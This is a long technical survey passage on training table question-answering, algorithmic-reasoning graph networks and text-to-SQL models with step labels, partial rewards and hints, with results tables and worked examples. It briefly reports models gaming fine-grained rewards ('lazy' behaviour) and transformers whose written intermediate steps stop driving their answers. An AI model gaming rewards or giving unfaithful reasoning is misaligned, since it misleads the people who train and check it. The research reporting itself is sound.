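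Accuracy rose most with the summed loss, as expected, because that method trains on every candidate in the list. With REINFORCE, answer accuracy on the development set rose only from 42.7% to 44.0%, but the share of questions answered by a correct program probably rose more, from about 26% to 33%, judging from these accuracies and the spurious rates.

Some spurious programs survived the filter. In one common pattern, the same number appears in two cells and the program reads the wrong one. In another, the program finds the largest value in the wrong region, which happens to equal the largest value in the right one.

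TAPAS gained little because it cannot express many of the programs that the labels describe. It has no operator for differences, which are common in statistical tables, and it cannot combine cells from different columns. Plain cell selections made up 98.7% of its correct answers. The program generator, trained with MAPO and no step labels, also did better with a language designed for hierarchical headers. Its test accuracy rose from 29.2% to 40.7%, a larger gain than the partial labels gave any model.

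### Which steps the network should perform itself

With a full SQL query, a developer can choose how much of the computation to leave to an interpreter. Mouravieff, Piwowarski and Lamprier (2024) compared several cut-off points in *Learning Relational Decomposition of Queries for Question Answering from Tables*. They turned each query into a graph of operations and executed part of it in advance. The network learned to write the results of that part, followed or preceded by the remaining operations, which an external program carried out at test time.

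The cut-off determines what the network writes for the Ana and Ben question. If only the reading of columns comes before the cut-off, the network copies the Player and Goals columns and writes the rest of the query. If the comparisons also come before it, the network writes "true, true, false" for the three players, along with the Goals column, the selection and the sum. If the selection does too, the network writes 3, 4 and "sum", the operands and operator of earlier sections in text form. If every operation comes before the cut-off, the network writes 7, and training uses only the answer.

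Mouravieff and colleagues tested robustness by shuffling the cells within each column. Ana's row might then contain Ben's goals and Cleo's assists, so a network that had memorised patterns in familiar tables would make more mistakes. The scores below are for validation questions, because the WikiTableQuestions test set has no SQL queries.

| Last operation the network performs itself | WikiTableQuestions | Shuffled | WikiSQL | Shuffled |
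|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading columns | 44.6% | 43.2% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Comparing values | 51.6% | 49.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% |
| Selecting rows | 58.6% | 53.6% | 89.4% | 79.5% |
| Sorting | 57.6% | 50.6% | 89.4% | 79.5% |
| Aggregating | 58.0% | 47.2% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Arithmetic | 56.6% | 47.8% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| All operations (TAPEX) | 55.2% | 43.4% | 86.8% | 77.3% |

All the other versions started from TAPEX. On WikiTableQuestions, the version that stopped after selecting the rows did best. With only 500 validation questions, the leading scores on intact tables are too close to separate, but shuffling the tables lowered this version's score by 5.0 points and TAPEX's by 11.8. OmniTab, a competing network trained on extra generated questions, fell 13.4 points, from 58.8% to 45.4%. When scoring ignored units such as "years", the version that stopped after selection scored 61.4% on the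 ordinary test set, TAPEX 57.9% and OmniTab 62.1%.

On shuffled WikiSQL tables, stopping one step earlier raised the score from 79.5% to 86.7%, so the best cut-off varies with the data. Across both datasets, results were most robust when the labels left aggregation and arithmetic to the interpreter. On arithmetic questions in WikiTableQuestions, the version that stopped after selection scored 52.0%, compared with 42.7% for the version that did the arithmetic itself.

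Leaving everything to the interpreter can fail on real tables. In one example, a column of years also contains the word "Career", so a query that subtracts the earliest year from the latest will not run. A network that copies out the relevant years can skip that cell. Shi and colleagues' parser, which writes complete SQL queries, scored 54.3% on manually cleaned tables but 27.2% on the original ones.

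### Labels from matching the answer

The easiest way to label cells or rows is to search for the answer, as TAPAS does for lookups, but this often finds several candidates. *Multi-Row, Multi-Span Distant Supervision For Table+Text Question Answering* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies HybridQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables and the passages linked to their cells. For about 40% of the training questions, the answer appears in more than one row, counting the passages linked to each row, and for some it appears in 19 rows. About 34.5% also have several matching spans of text.

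Their system, MITQA, first picks a row and then finds the answer in it. If B is the set of rows that contain the answer and p_r is the score of row r, the loss for the row picker is

L = min over r in B of (−ln p_r) − Σ ln(1 − p_r), over all rows r outside B

Suppose two rows contain the answer and have scores of 0.6 and 0.3. An ordinary loss would treat both as correct and push up the second row's logit by 0.7 and the first row's by only 0.4. The MITQA loss pushes up only the first row's logit and pushes the second neither up nor down. Like hard EM, it can lock in an early mistake, so Kumar and colleagues began training on questions with only one matching row.

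They applied the same idea to the answer extractor, training it only on the matching row that the row picker preferred rather than on every matching row. Within that row, they used a model trained on questions with a single match to choose the most plausible span. Together with the row loss, these changes raised the share of test answers that exactly matched the reference from 57.1% to 63.5%. Most of the gain came from training the extractor on one row per question, even though this left it with only a third as many examples.

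A single match can still be wrong, as Cleo's 7 goals would be for the question about Ana and Ben. The method suits HybridQA because few of its questions require a calculation.

### Labels from language models

A language model can write step labels for any question, including those that require a calculation. *Enhancing Free-Form Table Question Answering Models by Distilling Relevant-Cell-Based Rationales* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to list the relevant cells and their column headers for the questions in FeTaQA. Three people rated 50 of these lists for correctness, giving an average of 84.3 out of 100. Training on the lists raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 0.9 points for one small model and 0.8 for another. Training on ordinary step-by-step explanations raised it by 0.0 and 0.6.

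The lists helped far more when the small model could also read them at test time, which raised its score from 34.3 to 41.3. The lists it generated itself were rated only 65.4 for correctness, and when it read those instead, it scored lower than a model trained without any lists.

The form of the explanation also matters in text-to-SQL. In *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL* (2025), a small model trained on a larger model's free-form explanations produced the right result for 36.9% of questions, more than when trained on the reference queries alone. Training on explanations laid out as a structured plan raised this to 45.0%.

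Language models are less reliable at marking the relevant cells than at answering. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) asked five models to judge claims about scientific tables and to select the smallest set of cells that settles each claim. The best model got both the judgement and the exact set of cells right for 4.6% of claims, and the other four for none. Even under a looser test that counted a rough overlap as correct, no model got both right for half the claims.

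*From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's labels with human labels on eight benchmarks. The two agreed on 93.0% of decisions about whether a cell was relevant, but on only 73.2% of decisions about whether a reasoning step was correct. The second figure excludes the 46.9% of steps about which the human labellers were unsure. Two labellers would often agree about cells by chance, because most cells are irrelevant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, and it was still higher for cells (0.68) than for steps (0.48). On two of the benchmarks, steps were easier to label than cells.

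Even when 93% of cell labels are correct, many tables contain at least one mistake. If errors were independent, only 23% of 20-cell tables would have no mistakes.

Developers often filter model-written labels by checking the final answer. For *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, and a second model discarded any that did not lead to the reference answer. This removes many errors, but like answer-only training, it misses wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer, such as an explanation that adds up Ana's and Ben's assists.

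Labels derived from human-written SQL contain mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports annotation errors in 52.8% of a subset of BIRD's development questions and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow, a later benchmark. Many of these errors are in the question or background notes, not the query. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that in one corrected version of BIRD's development set, the query differs from the original for 16.1% of questions. The same paper reports errors in 18.2% of a sample of training problems and describes this as an underestimate.

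### What wrong labels do to training

The simple softmax model from earlier sections shows which errors do the most damage. Suppose that a share η of the labels for questions like the one about Ana and Ben mark the same wrong program, and that the model cannot tell which labels are wrong. With the loss −ln P − α ln p(labelled program), training ends with the following probability on the wrong program:

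- η, if the wrong program returns the right answer
- αη / (1 + α), if it returns a wrong answer

With α = 0.2 and 20% of the labels wrong, the sum of assists ends with a probability of 0.20. A program that returns a wrong answer ends with only 0.033, because the answer term counteracts the bad labels. Filtering labels by their answers therefore removes only the less harmful errors.

In this model, the correct program remains the most likely one until half of the labels are wrong. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. An annotator who misunderstands a phrase may mislabel every question that contains it, leaving no correct labels to offset the mistakes.

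No published study appears to have corrupted step labels by measured amounts in a table or SQL task, so the error rate at which step labels stop helping is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of reasoning. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), a model learned to combine two linked facts using training data with noise ratios of up to 0.4. It still handled new combinations at moderate noise, but did worse as the noise increased. Errors in both steps did much more harm than errors in the second step alone.

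*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small transformers to do two-step arithmetic and write down the intermediate result. When the share of wrong intermediate results in the training data passed a critical level, the models stopped relying on the intermediate results they wrote, and changing those results hardly affected the answer. The critical level depended on how much noise the questions contained.

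Models that write longer explanations can tolerate considerable error in the explanations they are trained on. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports no clear drop in accuracy when 5% to 20% of the training steps were corrupt. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on explanations swapped between unrelated school mathematics problems still solved 82% of problems like those in training, but never wrote a valid explanation. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) also reports that explanations unrelated to the problem worked about as well as correct ones. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), training on wrong explanations left final answers at least as accurate but made the written steps less accurate.

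These results probably do not apply to operand labels. A model that writes an explanation can still learn the answer from the answer's own label, but a cell selector that learns to mark the wrong cells will usually give wrong answers.

Later training can sometimes repair the damage from incorrect labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics solutions after corrupting between 10% and 100% of them with errors such as a wrong operand or operator. With two attempts per problem, accuracy fell from 43.61% with clean solutions to 13.80% when all were corrupted. Part of that fall came from wrong final answers, which appeared in two of the three kinds of corrupted example. Reinforcement learning with correct answers then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption,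 within half a percentage point of the model that had started from clean solutions.

Without fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning reached 35.00%. Fine-tuning on just eight three-line examples of incorrect addition raised the final score to 69.30%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that it learned to reason correctly from the rewards.

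This repair depends on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), performance fell by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong annotations in the reinforcement learning data increased. A model trained entirely on wrong annotations did worse than one rewarded only for using the right format.

Labels can also be too clean. Many text-to-SQL systems use one model to choose the relevant tables and columns and another to write the query from that selection. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (2025) points out that training the second model only on perfect selections leaves it unprepared for the first model's mistakes. Adding irrelevant columns to the training selections remedies this. *JOLT-SQL* (2025) adds the columns that the first model is most likely to mistake for relevant ones, so that the second learns to ignore them.

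## When prescribed steps hold a model back

A correct step label can still lower accuracy, because the procedure it describes may not suit a neural network. The CLRS benchmark is useful for studying this effect because the reference algorithm generates its hints without mistakes, and researchers can train the same network with or without them.

### How a graph network learns an algorithm

Most CLRS models are graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each node of a graph and update it using messages from other nodes. For sorting, each element of the list becomes a node, and every node can send messages to every other. The output is a pointer from each element to the one before it in sorted order.

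At each step, an encoder turns the input and the current hints into vectors. A processor then carries out a round of message passing, typically of this form:

h_v ← U(h_v, max over u of M(h_u, h_v, e_uv))

Here h_v is the vector of node v, e_uv describes the link from u to v, and M and U are small trained networks. A decoder predicts the next hints from the new vectors, and the model feeds these predictions back into the encoder for the next step. After the last step, another decoder computes the answer from the vectors.

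The training loss adds the hint errors from every step to the output error, which amounts to an auxiliary loss with α = 1.

Models train on lists and graphs of up to 16 elements, and the main test is whether they still work on larger inputs, usually with 64. A network that has learned the rule for moving from one state to the next could repeat it as often as a larger input requires. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) describes this as the fundamental aim of training on an algorithm's steps, but adds that finding the right hints is difficult. The hints need to contain enough information to guide the model without making the task needlessly complex.

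### Lower accuracy on larger inputs

Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, trained three networks from the original CLRS paper (MPNN, PGN and GAT) without hints and compared them with the published scores of the hint-trained versions. MPNN and PGN pass messages as described above, and GAT combines messages by attention. The scores are averages over all 30 algorithms.

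| Network | Validation (16 elements), with hints | Without | Test (64 elements), with hints | Without | Algorithms with a higher test score with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 96.6% | 93.8% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 8 of 30 |
| PGN | 89.5% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 57.0% | 10 of 30 |
| GAT | 95.7% | 78.8% | 44.7% | 49.5% | 14 of 30 |

Hints raised average accuracy on inputs of the training size but lowered it on inputs four times as large. On heapsort, MPNN scored 10.9% with hints and 63.7% without. On Jarvis' march, which finds the outline of a set of points, it scored 34.9% with hints and 95.5% without. But on finding bridges, the edges whose removal splits a graph, it scored 72.7% with hints and 30.4% without.

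The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The original CLRS team used a more elaborate method to choose its final models, which should have favoured the hint-trained networks. PGN also uses hints to decide which nodes exchange messages, so removing the hints changes its architecture. CLRS contains four sorting algorithms. Without hints, they are the same task apart from the number of steps, so the gains on them are not independent.

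Mahdavi and colleagues also tried to make hints useful, mostly on depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can before backtracking. The network did better with fewer hints, and no subset of hints beat training without any.

### Sequential steps and parallel networks

Insertion sort is a procedure that clearly doesn't suit the network. It sorts 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 in four steps, inserting one element at each. A graph network could in principle find all the pointers in one round. Each node sends its value to every other node, the message function M suppresses any value that is not smaller than the receiver's, and the maximum picks the largest of the rest. The node holding 5 would pick 4, the node holding 4 would pick 3, and so on. For 64 elements, insertion sort needs 63 steps, while this method needs one. A network trained on the hints must still predict every half-sorted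 list along the way.

Other algorithms suit the network much better. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest distance d from a starting node to every other node by repeating this update:

d_v ← min(d_v, min over u of (d_u + e_uv))

Here e_uv is the length of the link from u to v. The formula has the same structure as a round of message passing, except that it takes a minimum instead of a maximum, so M only has to learn to add two numbers. All the nodes update at once, as they do in the network.

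The 2022 results fit this explanation. Hints raised the test accuracy of all three networks on Bellman–Ford by 1.4 to 9.8 points, but lowered it for all three on each of the four sorting algorithms.

Supervising intermediate steps can also train a model to answer before it has the information it needs. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested a transformer that repeats the same layer to decide whether a path connects two nodes. Each repetition can bring in information from only one link further away, so a single repetition can't reveal whether a 12-link path exists. One version was nevertheless trained with a loss on its answer after every repetition. It scored roughly 65–70% on 12-link paths after a single repetition, evidently by using shallow patterns in the graphs, but failed on longer paths even with many repetitions.

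In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained one network on insertion sort with hints and another without, then compared their predicted pointers after every step on lists of 64 elements. Without hints, almost all the pointers reached their final values within the first few steps, whereas with hints they changed in a partly sequential order, as the hints were meant to teach. However, the hint-trained network struggled to learn how these intermediate pointers relate to its final output.

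Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that the network may treat the hints as a separate task. The architecture allows this because the output decoder reads the answer from the node vectors, not directly from the predicted hints.

The same applies to labels for tables. A label that requires the network to find the Goals column before the rows for Ana and Ben rules out finding the rows first, which works equally well. Labeling only the cells that contain 3 and 4 allows either order.

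### Training without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then improved the version without hints. Normally, removing the hints also removes the loop that decodes them and feeds them back, so the network does less computation at each step. They restored the loop but let the network learn what to pass through it. They also removed each element's position from the input when the answer does not depend on it.

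For some tasks, they added a self-supervised objective, which needs no labels for the steps. It uses pairs of inputs that an algorithm should process identically. For example, any sorting method based on comparisons takes the same steps on 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 as on 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, because the two lists have the same relative order. For element i of list X and its counterpart in the matching list X′, the loss at step t is

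−ln [exp φ(f_t(X, i), f_t(X′, i)) / Σ_j exp φ(f_t(X, i), f_t(X′, j))]

Here f_t(X, i) is the network's vector for element i after step t, φ is a trained measure of similarity, and the sum covers all elements j of X′. The loss is small when the vector for 5 is much more similar to the vector for 0.9 than to the others. It trains the network to treat matching inputs alike at every step, but does not specify what the steps should be.

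The table below gives some of their test F1 scores, as percentages. Hint-ReLIC, an earlier method, uses hints and also trains the network to give the same result for a step when irrelevant parts of the input change, such as the elements that bubble sort is not currently comparing.

| Algorithm | Ordinary hints | Standard version without hints | Improved version without hints | With the self-supervised loss | Hint-ReLIC |
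|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 | 92.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 93.4 | 95.0 | 97.0 | – | 97.7 |
| Prim (cheapest connecting tree) | 87.6 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 | – | 72.2 |
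| Depth-first search | 39.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 | – | – |

The improved version without hints beat ordinary hint training on 14 of the 18 algorithms. Four of those 14 are sorting algorithms that share a single model's score, so counting them once gives 11 wins on 15 tasks. Hint-ReLIC scored higher than the improved networks, including those with the self-supervised loss, on 10 of the 17 algorithms that have results for both. Much of the harm from hints in the earlier comparisons may therefore come from how the networks used them.

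The self-supervised loss replaces step labels with knowledge of which inputs an algorithm should treat alike. Such inputs are easy to identify for sorting, where the loss raised the score by 8 points. The loss made almost no difference for spanning trees. For shortest paths, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could not easily find pairs of such inputs that were varied enough to teach the network anything.

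### Algorithms that still benefit from hints

Hints can still be useful with a more powerful network. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) describes a network that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes instead of for every node. It updates the vector for (i, k) by combining the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) across all possible intermediate nodes j at once. It averaged 96.6% on CLRS, compared with 80.0% for a standard hint-trained network. The 96.6% figure uses the better of two versions for each algorithm, one with hints and one without.

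| Algorithm | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0% | 75.1% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| Matrix chain order | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| Quickselect | 52.6% | 80.3% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.2% | 96.2% |
| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |

Hints helped on only 6 of the 30 algorithms. Without hints on those six, the network's average would have been about 1.9 points lower. Depth-first search gained most. It leaves little choice of route, because CLRS requires the neighbour with the lowest index when several are available, and a different choice early on can change most of the output. The other three algorithms in the table that gained from hints solve small subproblems and build larger solutions from them, so their recorded states contain results that the network needs anyway.

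Floyd–Warshall also builds on earlier results, yet its score was 32 points lower with hints. The reference algorithm processes intermediate nodes one at a time, while this network processes them all in parallel, and this mismatch may explain the loss. The number of layers is another possible cause. Predicting hints takes more memory, so Yu and colleagues gave the networks with hints 8 layers and the others between 32 and 80. They caution that their results do not show that hints are inherently a disadvantage.

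Developers can't decide whether to use hints by looking only at the algorithm, because the effect can also depend on the network. For binary search, hints raised MPNN's score from 7.1% to 36.8% in the 2022 comparison but lowered this newer network's score by 70 points.

### Checking which algorithm a network learned

The strongest argument for hints, which Numeroso also makes, is that sorting algorithms cannot be distinguished by their answers alone. This matters to someone who needs the network to follow a particular procedure, for example so that they can inspect its steps, but not to someone who only wants a sorted list.

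Hints also let an observer compare the network's behaviour with the prescribed steps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, did this for the official CLRS model. During training, its output loss fell quickly while its hint loss barely moved. They also applied the output decoder to the node vectors after each step, for 64 lists of 16 elements. The decoded output was fully sorted for 13 lists after step 3 and for 32 after step 4. Insertion sort itself finished at step 14 for 5 lists and at step 15 for the other 59.

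The model had evidently found a shortcut, despite training on hints for a different procedure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained it for only 1,000 updates, a tenth as many as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used, so it might have followed the hints more closely with longer training. They also note that an early sorted list does not show which method the model used.

They then designed a network that could follow insertion sort closely. It arranges the elements in a chain, and at each step it can only swap neighbours. Each node has one of six discrete states, which mark roles such as "left element in the current comparison". The network receives the result of each comparison as an input, so it does not have to learn to compare values. They trained it on the correct states and values at every step, using only lists of 16 elements. It then sorted every test list of 64 and 128 elements correctly, and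 all of its intermediate states were correct.

This success depended on one more label, which marked when the current element had reached its place. An extra loss trained a special node, which collects information from the whole chain, to recognise that point. Without that loss, the network sorted none of the lists, even at the training length, although it still had correct labels for every state and value. Its inputs contained the information it needed, but training on the other labels did not teach the network to use it. Prescribed steps can work extremely well, but here the designers had to build most of the algorithm into the network and supervise the one decision it could not learn without a label.

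### Errors that build up over many steps

Longer inputs need more steps, and every step is another chance to make a mistake. With one swap or comparison per step, insertion sort takes about 70 steps on average for a random list of 16 elements and about 4,200 for a list of 128. If a network got each step right 99.9% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would sort 93% of the shorter lists correctly but only 1.5% of the longer ones.

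The insertion-sort network by Mylonas and Spyropoulos limits this problem by rounding its node states to exact codes after every step, so small errors cannot accumulate. Rounding alone is not enough, because Mahdavi and colleagues had tried several ways of rounding the vectors in their networks, with and without hints, and none improved accuracy on larger inputs.

Long runs can also fail even when a network has learned every hint perfectly. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) studied breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting node by one link per step. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far, and the procedure suits a graph network well. They trained 23 copies of a network from different random initial weights and tested them on chains of 64 tightly connected groups of nodes. Six copies worked correctly at first but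 then marked nodes as reached long before the search could have got there, although all six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs.

The training graphs were too small to rule out this behaviour. In 99% of them, the search reached every node within five steps, so the hints gave the network little guidance for later steps. The network also received each node's number of neighbours as an input. Every node in the test chains had at least 15 neighbours, but only one of the 61,200 training nodes had that many. These unusual inputs gradually pushed the network's hidden vectors towards the value that means "reached". The network rounded the set of reached nodes before feeding it back, but did not round the hidden vectors. When the researchers reset those vectors to zero every four steps, five of the six copies worked correctly.

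Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not train a version without hints, so their experiment does not show that hints caused the failure. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise reports that training transformers on complete step-by-step solutions did not guarantee generalisation. For breadth-first search, the researchers solved the problem by making the training data more varied. After they added just 200 densely connected graphs, all 23 copies worked correctly on every test graph.

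## Rewarding intermediate choices in text-to-SQL

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a database query, usually after reading the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns. Datasets such as BIRD and Spider include reference queries, called gold queries. Running a gold query gives the right result, and parsing it gives a list of the tables and columns it uses. Gold queries therefore provide step labels with almost no extra work, as textbook algorithms do.

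For the Ana and Ben question, the list contains the table players and the columns Player and Goals. A short program can extract such a list from every gold query, which gives developers labels for one intermediate choice without further annotation. The list records exactly what the gold query used, but it is less reliable as a record of what the question needs, because another correct query may use different columns and some gold queries are wrong. Unlike the hints in CLRS, the list does not specify the order of steps.

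### Partial rewards or a simple one

In 2025, two groups came to opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning should use these labels. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, argued that a reward for the right result alone is too sparse, because a query with one wrong filter earns no more than a hopeless one. They added several partial rewards:

R = 3·R_exec + 2·R_judge + R_schema + R_ngram + R_syntax + R_format

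- R_exec is 1 if the query returns the same result as the gold query.
- R_judge is a language model's score for a query with a wrong result, after comparing it with the gold query.
- R_schema is the number of tables and columns that both queries use, divided by the number that either uses.
- R_ngram is the same measure for pairs of neighbouring tokens.
- R_syntax is 1 if the query runs, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout.

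Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argued that elaborate rewards encourage models to collect points without solving the task. Their reward has only three levels:

R = 1 if the result is right, 0.1 if the query runs but the result is wrong, and 0 otherwise

The table below shows both formulas applied to the running example, assuming that every response has the right layout, that brackets and commas count as tokens, and that the judge's score lies between 0 and 1. The ranges depend on that score.

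| Query | Result | Reward with partial credit | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Ana's and Ben's goals | 7 | 7.00 | 1 |
| Sum of their assists | 7 | 6.25 | 1 |
| Cleo's goals | 7 | 6.17 | 1 |
| Ana's goals only | 3 | 3.50 to 5.50 | 0.1 |
| Sum of a Points column that does not exist | Error | 2.25 to 4.25 | 0 |

The simple reward gives the first three queries the same score, an example of the failure to distinguish between queries that Nair and colleagues describe. The partial rewards favour the correct one. The schema score alone would not do this, because the lookup of Cleo's goals uses the same table and columns as the gold query.

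Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights so that no wrong query can outscore a correct one. The weights do not quite guarantee this if every component runs from 0 to 1. A wrong query that closely resembles the gold query could score almost 6, while a correct query with different columns and wording could score little more than 5.

#### What the two groups measured

Pourreza and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 8,026 questions from BIRD, adding one reward at a time. They tested each version twice on BIRD's 1,534 development questions, the second time giving the model only the tables and columns that the gold query uses.

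| Rewards | Accuracy | Accuracy with the right tables and columns supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Right result only | 62.32% | 68.90% |
| Plus valid syntax | 62.84% | 68.97% |
| Plus tables and columns | 63.10% | 69.23% |
| Plus token pairs | 63.75% | 69.94% |
| Plus judge | 64.01% | 70.66% |

Together, the partial rewards added 1.69 points, or 26 questions. The reward for tables and columns added 0.26 points, or four questions. Each figure comes from a single run, and a score near 63% on this test has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The steady rise suggests that the partial rewards help as a group, but it does not show that the reward for tables and columns contributed.

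The schema reward also had little room to improve the selection of tables and columns, because another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had already removed most irrelevant ones before the 7-billion-parameter model received the schema. The overlap with the gold list was 92.17% before the schema reward and 92.95% after it. The complete set of rewards helped just as much when the model received exactly the right tables and columns, so most of its benefit probably came from other parts of the query.

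The same study compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the gold queries, which supervises every token. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on BIRD from 58.73% to 61.53% but lowered it from 77.85% to 68.08% on Spider, which was not in the training data. Reinforcement learning with all the rewards reached 78.72% on Spider, so using the gold query to score the model's own attempts transferred far better than training the model to copy it.

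Yao and colleagues reached 68.9% on the same BIRD questions with 7 billion parameters, 70.1% with 14 billion and 70.5% with 32 billion. These scores are higher than those of Pourreza and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from changes other than the reward. Using the simple reward throughout, Yao and colleagues raised their 32-billion-parameter system from 64.9% to 70.5% by switching to online training, starting from a model already fine-tuned on SQL, and improving the prompt. That gain is more than three times what Pourreza and colleagues gained from all their partial rewards.

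Yao and colleagues report that none of the alternative rewards they tried helped significantly, and that finer-grained rewards led to "lazy" behaviour, in which models obtained short-term rewards instead of producing a correct query. They give no figures for these alternatives.

GRPO's normalisation may explain this behaviour. Suppose all four attempts at a question are wrong, but two of them run. Under the simple reward they earn 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct attempts and two failures would give the same advantages. The small reward for running therefore affects training on questions the model cannot yet answer as strongly as a reward for correctness would. Each additional partial reward gives wrong attempts more ways to differ, and GRPO magnifies those differences too.

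For a closer comparison, Yao and colleagues retrained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on BIRD alone. It scored 66.49%, which they compared with 64.21% for *Reasoning-SQL*. But in *Reasoning-SQL*, Pourreza and colleagues report 64.21% for a model that was only given three worked examples in its prompt, not trained with their rewards. Their trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.31%, so the gap is 1.2 points instead of 2.3. With 7-billion-parameter models from the same family, the two approaches score about the same, with 63.9% for the simple reward and 64.01% for the partial ones.

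Even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward. Yao and colleagues removed training questions whose gold query returned nothing, while Pourreza and colleagues removed those that two large models had flagged as incorrect. Only Pourreza and colleagues used a second model to filter the schema. The evidence from 2025 is consistent with partial rewards having a small benefit or none.

Partial credit can also be based on the result instead of the steps. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes Think2SQL, a system that scores the returned rows for completeness and precision. This kind of reward distinguishes nearly correct results from completely wrong ones without labelling any intermediate choices.

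### Credit for a separate step

Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a schema reward in *TRUST-SQL*, where choosing columns is much harder because the model does not receive the schema and has to discover it by querying the database. Each attempt has four phases, called Explore, Propose, Generate and Confirm.

One BIRD question asks for the phone numbers of directly funded charter schools that opened after 1 January 2000. In the Explore phase, a 4-billion-parameter model listed the tables, read their definitions and looked at the values in the funding column, where it found the phrase "Directly funded". It then proposed a list of tables and columns, generated and ran a query, and confirmed its answer. The whole process took six turns. When the model received the whole schema at the start, it wrote a query that covered all charter schools, without checking the funding column.

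The Propose phase helps somewhat even without a reward. In a pilot study with an untrained Qwen3-8B, invented tables and columns caused 26.4% of failures when the model could explore and then answer directly. Adding the Generate phase reduced the share to 14.2%, and then adding the Propose phase reduced it to 2.8%. In a separate test with a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the Propose phase raised accuracy from 45.1% to 46.2% before any reinforcement learning.

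More importantly, the proposal marks the point at which the search for columns ends, so training can treat the tokens before and after it differently. Jian and colleagues used two rewards:

- R_full is 1 for the right result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns a wrong result, or 0 for one that fails, plus 0.1 for following the required format.
- R_schema is 1 if the proposed tables and columns exactly match the gold list and the final query returns the right result. Otherwise it is 0.

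GRPO normalises each reward separately within a group of attempts, which gives two advantages, A_full and A_schema. The loss is L_full + λ·L_schema, where λ is the weight of the schema reward. Leaving aside clipping and differences in length, the push on each token is proportional to

- A_full + λ·A_schema, for tokens up to the last proposal
- A_full, for all later tokens

They compared this method with training on the outcome alone and with adding 0.25·R_schema to a single total, whose advantage applies to every token.

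| Reward | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 60.9% |
| Outcome and schema in one total | 58.7% |
| Separate advantages, λ = 0.125 | 64.0% |
| Separate advantages, λ = 0.25 | 64.5% |
| Separate advantages, λ = 0.375 | 54.2% |

The same labels lowered accuracy by 2.2 points when their reward was added to the total and raised it by 3.6 points when only the earlier tokens received that reward. The paper's headline figure, a 9.9% relative improvement over standard GRPO, uses the 58.7% run as its baseline. The relative improvement over training on the outcome alone is 5.9%.

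#### Why the destination of the credit matters

Suppose all four attempts at the Ana and Ben question end with the correct query. Two propose exactly the right columns, and the other two also list Assists but never use it. With the outcome reward alone, all four advantages are zero. When the rewards are summed into a single total, the attempts earn 1.35, 1.35, 1.1 and 1.1, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

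| Tokens | Outcome only | One total | Separate advantages, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact list: search and proposal | 0 | +1 | +0.25 |
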